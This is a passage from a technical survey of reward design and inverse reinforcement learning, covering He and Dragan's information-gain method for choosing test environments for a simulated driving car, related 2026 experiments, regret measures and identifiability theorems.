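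They treat the design process itself as a decision problem. Its state consists of the set of environments the designer has considered so far, which the program can observe, and the true reward, which it can't. The program's action is to add an environment to the set, after which it observes the proxy reward the designer writes in response. The goal is to choose environments so that the program's final belief about the true reward leads to good behaviour, as judged by that reward, wherever the system is eventually used.

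The program cannot optimise this goal directly, because the true reward and the environments in which people will use the system are both unknown. He and Dragan maximise information gain instead. If the program identified the true reward exactly, it could plan perfectly in any environment and its regret would be zero. Until then, the choice that gains the most information can differ from the one that reduces regret the most. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a program seeking information about the reward might query precise values in places it has already learned to avoid, which is one reason to consider expected regret as an alternative criterion.

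Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. The designer writes a proxy, either for all the environments so far or, in independent design, for the newest one alone.
2. The program updates its belief using the designer model.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development environments.
4. It estimates the information gain of each candidate.
5. It adds the candidate with the highest estimate to the set and shows it to the designer.

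The program represents its belief as a collection of 500 particles. Each particle is a complete set of reward weights, which is six numbers in the driving task, and regions with more particles have higher probability. To update the belief, the program calculates how likely the designer's latest proxy would be under each particle, then draws a new collection in proportion to those likelihoods. The new collection tends to repeat particles with high likelihoods and omit those with low ones. This takes much less computation than covering the space of weights with a grid, which would have a million points with only ten values for each of the six weights.

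He and Dragan's program picks the environment that is best for the next answer and ignores later questions, although they acknowledge that planning several rounds together could do better. For questions that ask people to compare trajectories, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a program that always picks the best next question needs at most about ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible sequence to get within a fraction ε of its information. Getting 95% of the information therefore takes at most about three times as many questions. The proof assumes a finite set of questions and exact calculations. He and Dragan's program meets neither assumption, because it picks from 64 random candidates and approximates the calculations with 500 particles.

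Estimating information gain also takes a lot of computation. The program has to average over many possible answers, and for each one it has to compute another average to work out how that answer would change the belief. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the mean squared error of the standard method for such nested averages falls no faster than the amount of computation to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Newer methods that they review achieve the ordinary rate.

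He and Dragan use a shortcut to predict the designer's next answer. The program draws a true reward from its belief and assumes the designer would write that same reward. The full method would also draw a proxy that a designer with that true reward might write. He and Dragan report that the shortcut works well in practice.

The shortcut changes only how the program generates the designer's imagined answer. It assumes she makes no mistakes, but the program still uses the noisy designer model to update the belief on that answer. In the first flight environment, a true penalty of 6 would produce an imagined answer of 6, but the information gain would still be zero because every penalty leads to the same ticket. In the second environment with β = 1, the shortcut gives 0.43 bits instead of the correct 0.42. The error could be larger where designers make more mistakes, but it affects the program's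 choice only if it changes which environment scores highest.

Most of the computing time goes into planning. To find out whether two rewards lead to different behaviour in an environment, the program has to work out the best behaviour under each. With 500 particles and 64 candidates, this makes 32,000 planning problems per round. He and Dragan's planner produced 2.57 trajectories per second when it worked on one environment at a time, so each suggestion would have taken about three and a half hours. Planning 500 trajectories in a batch raised the speed to 157.72 per second and reduced the time per suggestion to four minutes.

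That speed depended on a simple simulated car whose movements and rewards are smooth functions, so the planner could improve many trajectories at once by following gradients. Many systems lack such a planner and must learn by trial and error. If learning took even one minute for each combination of reward and environment, 32,000 combinations would take 22 days on a single machine. He and Dragan consider this naive approach intractable and leave combining their method efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

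The program can also miss useful environments because it draws candidates at random. The driving task has about 274,000 development environments, and the program scores only 64 of them in each round. If 1% of the environments would reveal a particular error, there is a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) that none of them is among a round's candidates. Over nine rounds the program draws 576 candidates, and the chance of missing them all falls to 0.3%. But if only one environment in a thousand would reveal the error, that chance is still 56%. Choosing candidates by information gain saves the designer's time, but the program can choose a rare environment only if it happens to draw it. He and Dragan suggest searching continuously over the positions of cars and cones instead.

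The designer may also realise during the process that she needs a new feature. The program then adds a weight for that feature to every candidate reward and recalculates its belief from the beginning, using all her earlier proxies as evidence. It cannot extend the old belief, because the new feature may change the explanation for those proxies. For instance, a weight that seemed to reflect a dislike of stops might really have reflected a dislike of arriving late.

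### Fixed environments and chosen rewards

Mindermann and colleagues' active inverse reward design also maximises information gain, but it keeps the environment fixed and chooses a short list of rewards, called a query, for the designer to compare.

Asking the designer to compare a limited set of rewards can extract information from an environment even after she has found the best behaviour in it. Suppose there are three flights: a $7 nonstop day flight, a $6 one-stop night flight and an $8 one-stop day flight. If the traveller's penalty for a stop is 5, the $7 flight is best whether her night penalty is 0, 3 or 6. A perfect designer who can write any reward will therefore make the program buy that flight, and her answer won't show how she ranks the other two. If the query contains only a reward that buys the $6 night flight and one that buys the $8 day flight, her choice between them gives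 evidence about the night penalty. For a designer who makes no mistakes, choosing the best of five rewards has five possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal which of 120 possible orders she ranks them in.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this in two simulated tasks. In one, the program chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Most of the experiments used a million candidate rewards. After each of 20 queries, the researchers planned with the average reward under the belief and measured the regret in 100 new environments.

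Mindermann and colleagues first compared randomly chosen queries of 2, 10 and 50 rewards with the original form of inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from the complete list. They limited the candidates to 10,000 to keep the calculation feasible. Longer lists led to lower regret after the first query, because a long list is likely to include a reward that produces good behaviour. But after as few as five queries, a shorter list led to lower regret than the complete one. Once the designer has more or less identified the best behaviour in the training environment, indicating it again adds little information.

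In another experiment, they chose the queries by information gain. Each query contained five rewards from a pool of 100. There are about 75 million ways to pick five from 100, so the program built each query one reward at a time, adding the one that increased the information gain most. This took about 500 evaluations and worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries. The chosen queries led to substantially lower regret than random ones or a query containing the whole pool. The advantage over random queries grew with time, probably because a random query is less likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty as that uncertainty shrinks.

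The program could also ask the designer to set one weight while it held the others fixed. Choosing which weight to ask about improved the results and was enough to make them good, and choosing the fixed values as well improved them further. These queries helped even when the true reward was more complicated than a weighted sum, as long as the candidate rewards allowed for that complexity.

A computer gave all the answers and was as accurate on long lists as on short ones, which the researchers call unrealistic. A person who has to watch and compare 50 behaviours will probably answer less accurately than one who compares two. That would favour short lists even in the early rounds, where long lists did better in the simulations.

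Keeping the environment fixed makes the computation much easier, because the program can plan once for each of the 100 rewards in the pool, store the trajectories, and choose all its queries without planning again. He and Dragan's program has to plan again for every particle in every new candidate environment. But if the fixed environment is the first flight environment, every query about night penalties has an information gain of zero.

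### Choosing both

In small grid experiments, Liampas found that asking queries in several environments reduced the number of answers needed. With a single environment, the average reward under the belief came close to optimal after about 50 queries but never became fully optimal. When the program asked its queries in batches of environments, the average reward was almost optimal after about 30 belief updates, each from one answer in one environment. The program chose the queries by information gain but did not choose the environments, so this is evidence for using a variety of environments rather than for choosing them carefully. The comparison was also informal and used simulated answers.

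*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) selects the environment and the question together. The method draws many sets of reward weights from its belief, keeps a few that differ strongly from one another, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain and asks a person which one they prefer. It repeats this procedure while searching over the environment's settings, such as the terrain along a delivery robot's route or the positions of objects on a table. The search uses the scores of earlier environments to choose which settings to try next, so it depends less on chance than He and Dragan's use of 64 random candidates. In simulations and a user study, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods.

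A choice between two trajectories provides at most 1 bit, while a proxy with six weights could provide several, but tuning six weights takes much longer than watching two short clips. The most useful maps in Ratner and colleagues' experiments were also slow to design for, so the environment that gives the most information per answer may not give the most per hour. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. The criterion from He and Dragan has no such term, and to add one, someone would have to decide how many minutes a bit is worth.

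*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to demonstrations. An expert shows how to perform the task, and the program chooses the environment for the next demonstration from a fixed set. The program keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief, and measures how sharply the best behaviour in each environment would change if the weights moved slightly. If changing a weight would not affect the best behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there provide no information about that weight, however many the program collects. The program prioritises environments where the best behaviour is sensitive to the weights it has learned least about.

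Rainforth and colleagues criticise this kind of calculation because it relies on a guess about what the experiment is meant to find out. The guess may be badly wrong at the start, and the program will then misidentify which environments are informative. Villin and colleagues deal with this by having the program go through all the environments in turn until the estimate is reliable, before it starts choosing. In their experiments, this first phase could be much shorter than their theory requires, and the program learned equally good rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the other methods needed.

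## The driving experiments and regret on held-out environments

He and Dragan presented two tests of their algorithm at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2021. In one, a computer simulated the designer, and in the other, 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car. In both tests, environments chosen by information gain led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or for their apparent difficulty. Both tests were small, and the simulated designer was unusually easy to interpret.

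### The merging task

The car starts in the centre of the scene, on a three-lane highway, and has to merge into the leftmost lane. Two other cars drive at constant speed regardless of what the first car does, and two traffic cones stand on the road. A trajectory lasts ten time steps. The planner chooses steering and acceleration, looks ten steps ahead, and replans after five.

The reward's six features have different shapes. The penalties for deviating from the target speed and for control effort are squared. The features for the target lane, other cars and cones follow bell-shaped curves, so the penalty for being close to a car or cone is greatest at the object and fades to almost nothing further away. The penalty for leaving the road grows in proportion to the distance.

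Each of these terms is reasonable, but they are hard to balance. If speed has too much weight relative to closeness, the best trajectory may squeeze past a slower car, and if it has too little, the car may hang back and never merge. Weights that avoid both problems on one road may not avoid them on another with different gaps between the cars.

He and Dragan discarded placements of the cars and cones in which the autonomous car would start in a collision, but kept some unlikely ones, such as those in which another car runs into a cone. After rounding positions to a grid, they had about 91,000 deployment environments as the held-out set, alongside the 274,000 development environments.

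In the deployment environments, the other cars start within a narrower range centred on the autonomous car, so the traffic around it tends to be denser. In a 2020 workshop version of the work, He and Dragan used a similar pair of sets and described the deployment set as more difficult by design. The narrower range appears to lie inside the wider one, which favours the method, because the designer could in principle have met every deployment failure during development. A few held-out environments may even appear in the development set, but this hardly matters because a designer sees only about ten environments out of 274,000.

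### Relative regret

To score a reward, He and Dragan drew 500 deployment environments at random and measured the regret in each. They did not average the raw regrets, because the best and worst achievable rewards differ from one environment to another. They used relative regret instead:

Relative regret(w, M) = [R\*(best trajectory in M under R\*) − R\*(best trajectory in M under w)] / [R\*(best trajectory in M under R\*) − R\*(worst trajectory in M)]

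The result is 0 if the reward w leads to the best possible behaviour and 1 if it leads to the worst.

The flight-booking example shows how much this can change a score. Suppose the true night penalty is 3 and the proxy ignores night flights. The short trip in the table is the earlier choice between a $6 night flight and an $8 day flight, where the program buys the night flight. On the long trip, the choices are a night flight at $400 and day flights at $401 and $421, all nonstop. The program again buys the night flight, so the traveller's loss is 403, including the night penalty, instead of 401 for the cheaper day flight.

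| Trip | True loss with the proxy | Best available | Worst available | Raw regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Long | 403 | 401 | 421 | 2 | 2/20 = 0.1 |

The long trip has higher raw regret, but relative regret is ten times as high on the short trip because the program made the worst choice available there.

Relative regret also doesn't depend on the scale of the true reward. Multiplying every weight in the true reward by ten multiplies every raw regret by ten but leaves relative regret unchanged. This allows comparisons between designers whose true rewards have different scales.

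However, relative regret doesn't reflect how much is at stake. The traveller in the example would rather avoid losing 2 than losing 1, and in an environment with only two options, the wrong choice has a relative regret of 1 even if the options differ by a cent. On the highway, the worst trajectory is probably a crash or a long drive off the road. Compared with that, following another car too closely for ten steps might have a relative regret close to zero, so the average could be low even if the car did this on every road.

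### Simulated designers

For the first experiment, He and Dragan fixed one true reward and had a computer write proxies for it according to the designer model. They compared three rules for choosing the next environment. One picked the candidate with the highest information gain, another picked at random, and the third picked the most difficult environment first, where

difficulty = 1/d(car 1) + 1/d(car 2) + 1/d(cone 1) + 1/d(cone 2)

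and d is the distance from the autonomous car. They consider random choice and difficulty to be representative of how designers usually select tests. All three rules began from the same environment and ran for nine rounds.

The researchers ran the comparison with both joint design and Ratner and colleagues' independent design. After each round, they planned with the average weights under the belief and measured the relative regret.

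Choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret than choosing them at random or by difficulty in both kinds of design. It also led to lower regret than having the car simply optimise the designer's proxy. He and Dragan report these differences as statistically significant (p < 0.05) but give no percentages, so the ranking is more useful than any estimate of the gaps.

The program's advantage over the literal proxy is weaker evidence that choosing environments carefully helps. The program combined evidence from several rounds, while the literal car relied on a single noisy proxy, so some of the gain probably came from the inference. The comparison between the three selection rules is stronger evidence because all of them used the same inference. The difficulty rule even had one advantage, since it made the designer practise on crowded roads and the held-out roads were more crowded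 than the development ones.

The simulated designer's mistakes took the form assumed in the program, and none resembled the systematic habits Booth and colleagues found in experts. The true reward was also a weighted sum of the same six features, so it was in the hypothesis space from the start.

The program had one wrong assumption: its value for the designer's reliability, β, was too high. He and Dragan interpreted the proxies with β = 1 but generated them with β = 0.1 divided by the number of environments. They added this noise because proxies written for several environments otherwise came close to the true reward very quickly. With one environment, the program treated a proxy whose behaviour was worse by 5 units as about 148 times less likely (e⁵), when it was only 1.6 times less likely (e⁰·⁵). Information gain still produced the lowest regret, in a somewhat tougher test than the simulations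 of Mindermann and colleagues, where the assumed reliability was exactly right.

There were few independent runs. The main text mentions six random starting environments, while the appendix mentions five random seeds. Averaging over 500 deployment environments makes each run's score precise but doesn't add runs. Every run also used the same true reward, so the experiment can't show whether information gain would have performed best for a designer who cared much more about comfort, for example.

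### The edge-case ratio

He and Dragan also checked whether the environments their program proposed were edge cases. They divided the regret in the proposed environment by the average regret in deployment:

r(M) = E[Regret(w, M)] / E[average Regret(w, M′) over deployment environments M′]

E is an average over the rewards in the program's current belief. A ratio of 1 means the proposed environment is no more revealing than a typical deployment environment. Computing the ratio, like computing regret, requires the true reward, so a designer can't use it to choose tests.

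Suppose the true night penalty is 3, and the program still assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of the penalties 0, 3 and 6. If it proposes the choice between the $6 night flight and the $8 day flight, only a penalty of 0 leads to the wrong ticket, with a regret of 1, so the expected regret is 1/3. If that choice occurs in one of 50 deployment environments and the night penalty makes no difference in the other 49, the average expected regret across the 50 is 1/150, and the ratio of the proposed environment's expected regret to that average is 50. An environment with only day flights would have a ratio of 0.

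The program's proposals had the highest ratios of the three rules, although it never searched for failures directly. This is expected because information gain is low when all the probable rewards lead to the same behaviour, and there is also no regret in that case if the true reward is one of them. When the probable rewards lead to different behaviour, some of them must be wrong.

The ratio is an imperfect way to compare selection rules because a rule that has already led to a better belief has a smaller denominator. If two programs each propose an environment with an expected regret of 0.2, but their average deployment regrets are 0.1 and 0.04, their ratios are 2 and 5 even though the proposed environments are equally bad. The high ratios therefore depend partly on the lower regret in deployment.

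### Why difficult environments can be uninformative

The autonomous car crashed on a rather empty road with two other cars, which exposed a faulty proxy. The difficulty rule would give such a road a low priority. If four objects are each 2 units away, the difficulty is 4 × 1/2 = 2, while at 10 units it is 0.4. The formula is also sensitive to single objects, since a cone 0.25 units away adds 4, as much as four objects 1 unit away.

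The rule measures how hard it is to merge, not how likely the reward is to be wrong. Its ranking stays the same whatever the designer answers, so once she has corrected the proxy for the most crowded road, the rule moves on to the next most crowded one, which may be almost identical. He and Dragan found that it tended to generate repetitive environments with dense traffic that caused no failures, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

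Crowded roads might also leave the car with only one sensible option, such as braking, so nearly every plausible reward would lead to the same behaviour. On an open road, the car can overtake, follow or wait, and its choice depends on the reward weights.

Random tests can be repetitive too. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a maze with three goals and some lava, in which a program tries to infer the reward from an expert's routes. In the original maze and all the randomly generated ones, the expert's best route led to the goal in the top right corner, so adding more random mazes revealed nothing about the other two goals. A program that designed each new maze using what it had already inferred led the expert to a goal the program had not yet found in every round. After three rounds, it had located all three goals and some of the lava. This is a single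 illustrated maze, but it shows that random mazes can look different and still reveal the same information about the reward.

In the maze experiments of Villin and colleagues, the program often selected mazes that were impossible to solve. Their simulated expert acts at random when no action leads to more reward than another. When walls blocked every goal but the rest of the maze was open, the expert wandered evenly, which revealed that the reward was the same everywhere it could reach. A tester who discarded unsolvable mazes as faulty would have lost that information. Ranking mazes by difficulty would have selected them too, but their difficulty is not what made them informative.

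### The expert study

The 14 robotics experts all came from He and Dragan's institution. They took part over Zoom and had ten minutes to get used to the features. They then designed rewards over four rounds under each of the three selection rules. The order of the rules varied so that practice would not favour one of them. With three random seeds, this made 36 reward designs, according to the paper, but it is unclear how many each expert contributed.

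The researchers could not calculate regret without the experts' true rewards, so they used seven tests instead. A car failed a test at any time step in which it:

- exceeded the maximum speed
- fell below the minimum speed, for example by backing up
- steered or accelerated uncomfortably hard
- hit another car
- hit an object
- left the road
- drove in the wrong lane while merging.

A trajectory's score was its total number of failures over all time steps. Rewards designed with information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments.

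This score gives every violation the same weight. A car that speeds slightly for three steps scores 3, while a car that touches another car for one step scores 1. The average can therefore improve while crashes become more common, and readers cannot tell from the total whether that happened.

The researchers also showed the experts how the car would drive in each proposed environment under their latest proxy. The experts rated the behaviour on two seven-point scales, and the difference between the ratings indicated how much of an edge case the environment was. Environments chosen by information gain scored better than those chosen by the difficulty rule. He and Dragan do not claim that information gain beat random choice on this measure, and they report no significance test for either result from the expert study.

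Even so, the study addresses the biggest gap in the simulations, because the experts made their own mistakes instead of following the designer model. It would be more convincing with participants from elsewhere, because colleagues at the institution where the method originated are probably familiar with weighted sums and this kind of driving simulator. An engineer new to both might produce rewards that are harder to interpret.

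In the workshop version, He and Dragan acted as the designers themselves, without knowing which rule had proposed each environment. Their reward had 11 features instead of six. Information gain again led to fewer violations than the other rules, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the particular features. The test wasn't independent, because they were evaluating their own method, but hiding the source of each environment removed the most obvious way to favour it.

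### Violation counts as a way to choose tests

The seven tests could also select environments. A program would run the current proxy in many environments and show the designer the one with the most violations. He and Dragan describe this as common practice in industry. With 64 candidate environments, it requires solving 64 planning problems, compared with 32,000 for calculating information gain.

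He and Dragan did not include this rule in their experiments, so they argue against it using examples. In the proposed environments that experts had rated most clearly as edge cases, they found that the car passed all seven tests. It narrowly avoided a collision in three of these environments.

The collision test records a violation only when the distance between the cars is at or below a fixed minimum. If the minimum were one metre, passing at 1.05 metres would score zero, just like passing at ten metres. Tailgating also scores zero, because a car can follow another much too closely while staying within the speed limits, keeping to its lane and touching nothing. A program that searches for high violation counts therefore won't favour these environments. An eighth test for following distance would catch tailgating, but someone would have to anticipate the problem to add it.

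The count of failed tests can also be high when nothing is wrong with the reward. Braking hard fails the comfort test, but it is the right response to an accident ahead. This was one reason He and Dragan kept the tests out of the reward function.

Near misses may also be more informative than crashes. Almost any designer would correct a reward that causes a crash, so the program can predict that correction. Designers may disagree about whether it is acceptable to pass another car closely, so a designer's answer in that case is evidence of how much speed she would give up for more distance. He and Dragan suggest that such environments make the designer specify her "decision boundaries" more precisely.

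This argument is in some tension with the expert study, which used violation counts as its main measure of success. The counts can't show whether information gain reduced near misses and tailgating on the held-out roads. The experts' ratings do cover such behaviour, but only in the proposed environments. Violation counts are still a sensible way to find crashes, and a designer could easily use them alongside a method based on information gain.

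### Related experiments from 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the driving experiments or a larger test with written reward functions. There is also no proof that the method finds edge cases, and He and Dragan say their work still needs a formal analysis. However, two groups have tested the choice of environments when people or simulated experts give answers other than written reward functions.

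Villin and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations. In one experiment, they generated sets of ten small environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Some sets were evenly varied, meaning that a reward learned in one environment worked about equally poorly in each of the others. In the unevenly varied sets, some environments were nearly interchangeable and others were unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they planned with the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst-case regret, using a version of the measure that also gives credit for some randomness in behaviour. The table gives this regret averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

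| How the program chose environments | Evenly varied sets | Unevenly varied sets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each in turn at first, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the unevenly varied sets, choosing environments by information gain from the start reduced worst-case regret by 36% compared with taking turns, but the reduction was only 9% in the evenly varied sets. A program that maximises information gain visits environments almost in rotation when each has something different to reveal. Taking turns wastes demonstrations when many environments are redundant. In a third kind of set, where every environment revealed the same things about the reward, it made no difference how the environments were chosen.

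This suggests that careful selection helps a designer most when the development set contains many near-duplicates and a few unusual cases, as most collections of recorded traffic probably do. The experiment is bigger than the highway one, but its simulated expert follows the assumed model exactly, including the amount of randomness, so it does not address human error.

Tung and colleagues asked simulated users which of two trajectories they preferred in three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and delivering food across a street network. Each task had ten users with different true weights, so the results don't depend on a single true reward as He and Dragan's do. With the same method for constructing questions, searching for informative environments led to more accurate rewards than using random ones in all three tasks.

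With simulated users, another random method was no worse than choosing environments in the delivery task. Its trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they were more varied. But the 25 people in the user study found its questions harder to answer. The researchers told them which preferences to express, and they answered six questions for each method in each task. In the delivery task, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.78 with chosen environments and 0.57 with this random method, a significant difference. In the table task, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but the difference was not significant. The two methods also generated trajectories differently, so the user study can't isolate the effect of choosing the environment.

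The correlation does not measure regret either. Tung and colleagues calculated it over a grid of feature values, which may not resemble the options a robot faces on a given street. A learned reward with a correlation of 0.97 could still rank the wrong route higher wherever two routes are close in value, and the regret would depend on how often that happened and how much worse the chosen routes were.

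## Why a few chosen environments can be enough

He and Dragan's method still lacks a proof, but there are theorems about inverse reinforcement learning. In that setting, a person demonstrates the best behaviour in each environment instead of writing a reward for it, and an observer tries to work out the person's reward. The reward is identifiable from a set of environments if no other reward fits the best behaviour in all of them. A written reward that works well provides similar evidence, because optimising it produces the behaviour a demonstrator would have shown.

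The argument that a few environments can be enough has four steps:

1. If two rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every environment, it does not matter which of them is true.
2. Otherwise, some environment distinguishes them, and the best behaviour there counts against one of them.
3. A well-chosen environment can halve the range of possible values for every part of the reward at once, whatever the demonstrator does.
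4. Repeated halving shrinks a range quickly, so a handful of environments can determine the reward closely enough for low regret everywhere.

### Differences that never affect behaviour

Suppose one reward gives four states the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is a shifted and rescaled copy of the first, so both lead to the same behaviour in every environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this representational unidentifiability. No experiment can distinguish such rewards, so they adopt the convention of rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1.

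This convention suits tasks that never end, which is the case they analyse. If an agent can end a task by reaching a target, adding a constant to the reward can change its behaviour, because an extra point for every time step may give it a reason to stay away from the target. The observer also has to assume that the reward is not the same in every state, since any behaviour would be optimal under such a reward and it would fit every demonstration.

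Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards recommend different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments tested so far. The missing lava penalty is an example. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to location x. The agent might care only about x, or it might also receive a smaller reward at y, which is on the way. A second maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding too. In a third maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives evidence about the relative value of x and y.

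### How a demonstration rules out rewards

If a demonstrator always behaves optimally, her choice must be at least as good under her true reward as anything else she could have done. For a weighted sum of features, each alternative provides one inequality:

w · φ(chosen) ≥ w · φ(alternative)

Here w is the list of weights and φ is the list of feature values. Each inequality makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and removes everything on one side. After several demonstrations, only the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities remain.

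In the flight-booking example, suppose the night penalty p could be any number from 0 to 6. If the traveller picks the $8 day flight over the $6 night flight, then 8 ≤ 6 + p, so p is at least 2. If she then picks a $6 night flight over a $10 day flight, p is at most 4. These two choices narrow the possible values of p from between 0 and 6 to between 2 and 4.

The size of a cut depends on the environment. A price difference of $2 could remove as little as a third of the original range. A difference of $3 removes half whichever flight she picks, which is the largest cut that one choice can guarantee.

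### A binary search on every state at once

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can choose the tasks freely needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find the reward of every state to within ε. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are.

In this setting, each task adds a known task reward to the person's unknown reward. For a self-driving car, the unknown reward might reflect considerate driving, while the task reward gives points for parking. Let r(s) be the person's unknown reward in state s, between −1 and 1, and let b(s) be the task reward that the observer picks. Since adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which behavior is best, the observer can choose one reference state and set both r and b to 0 there.

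The proof uses the same simple environment every time. In each state other than the reference state, the demonstrator can either stay there forever or move to the reference state and remain there. Staying earns r(s) + b(s) at every step and leaving earns 0. The best policy therefore stays if r(s) is above −b(s) and leaves if it is below.

The observer can set the threshold −b(s) separately for each state, and puts it in the middle of the range still possible for that state. Each demonstration then halves every range. After n tasks, each range has length 2/2ⁿ, so its midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of the true value. This error is at most ε once n is at least log₂(1/ε), which proves the result.

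Six tasks give an accuracy of 1/64, or about 0.016, so reaching 0.01 takes a seventh, which gives 1/128, or about 0.008. The table shows the same seven tasks for two states, with true rewards of 0.3 and −0.62.

| Task | Threshold for the first state | Best action (true reward 0.3) | Threshold for the second state | Best action (true reward −0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay | 0 | Leave |
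| 2 | 0.5 | Leave | −0.5 | Leave |
| 3 | 0.25 | Stay | −0.75 | Stay |
| 4 | 0.375 | Leave | −0.625 | Stay |
| 5 | 0.313 | Leave | −0.563 | Leave |
| 6 | 0.281 | Stay | −0.594 | Leave |
| 7 | 0.297 | Stay | −0.609 | Leave |
| Final estimate | 0.305 | | −0.617 | |

An accurate reward estimate leads to low regret in any environment with the same states. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of the states it visits, so if every state's estimate is within ε of the truth, every policy's estimated average reward is too. The policy that looks best under the estimate can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2ε per step. After seven tasks, this bound is below 0.02, and it applies to worst-case regret as well as average regret.

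A few environments can be enough because each demonstration contains many decisions. With 100 states, seven complete policies contain 7 × 99 = 693 decisions to stay or leave. The theorem therefore guarantees that few environments are needed, but it doesn't guarantee that the demonstrator will have little work.

The observer doesn't need task rewards to do this. In their earlier paper, Amin and Singh vary only how actions lead from one state to another. They first find the best and worst states with two knockout tournaments, in which the agent chooses between many pairs of states in the same environment. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state or the best. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the value of staying on a scale from worst to best. The whole method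 takes O(log(d/ε)) environments, where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough, 14 for the tournaments and 6 for the gambles.

### When the observer cannot choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues also studied an agent that must handle whatever tasks arrive, even if an adversary picks them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's regret exceeds ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.

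The agent keeps track of the possible rewards using an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of the d unknown weights. It acts as if the reward at the centre were true. After a mistake, the demonstration shows that the true reward is on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), and the cuts never remove a small region around the true reward. The volume can therefore shrink only so many times, and the total number of mistakes is at most

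2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For a reward with six weights between −1 and 1, suitably scaled features and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is 578 mistakes. If the person shows single trajectories instead of complete policies, the bound grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε².

Amin and colleagues proved that, against an adversary, any algorithm's worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). Their adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong. For six weights and a tolerance of 0.01, their proof guarantees an average of at least 7.5 mistakes. The gap between 7.5 and 578 is large, so the number of mistakes a good algorithm would make is still uncertain. But the lower bound does show why choosing the tasks is valuable, because an observer who designs them can ask about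 every weight together, while an adversary can make the agent learn about the weights one by one.

The limit on mistakes also does not restrict when they happen. The agent might complete a million easy tasks before it meets one that exposes an error, and by then it may be working somewhere an error does serious harm.

Random testing before deployment has a similar weakness. If one environment in 1,000 is distinguishing, 50 random tests miss them all about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). If there are five separate errors, each exposed by a different one in 1,000 environments, a tester needs about 2,300 random tests on average to find all five, while someone who could build the right environments would need only five.

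Errors that occur only in rare environments add little to average regret, so choosing test environments helps most when a single failure would be serious or when the rare environments may become common later.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

Testers usually have to choose from environments they already have. Amin and Singh analysed a greedy rule for this case, which picks the best environment for the next demonstration only. For each environment, the rule finds the demonstration that would eliminate the smallest volume of possible rewards, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. Information gain instead averages over the possible demonstrations.

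They proved that if some strategy can guarantee a certain amount of progress with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that amount with at most n · ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume. At every step, some environment is guaranteed to close at least 1/n of the remaining gap, so after B steps at most a fraction (1 − 1/n)^B of the gap is left, which is less than e^(−B/n). If the best strategy uses 10 environments, the greedy rule needs at most 47 to reduce the gap to 1% of the starting volume. Bıyık and colleagues found the same kind of logarithmic factor for questions about trajectories.

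Amin and Singh tested the rule on mazes with 100 locations. One location had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The program could choose only where to put walls. It could not compute the greedy rule exactly, so it compared 10 sampled mazes in each round using 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 rounds, the largest error in any location's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as one of the smaller rewards, so random mazes left some of those rewards hard to distinguish from 0. The random methods also appeared to stop improving, probably because their mazes kept revealing the same information.

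However, testing can remove most of the volume without reducing regret much. Suppose a reward has six weights, and testing has narrowed five of them to 40% of their original ranges. The remaining volume is about 1% of the original (0.4⁵), but the sixth weight could still be anywhere in its range. If that weight is the penalty for hitting another car, regret could still be high.

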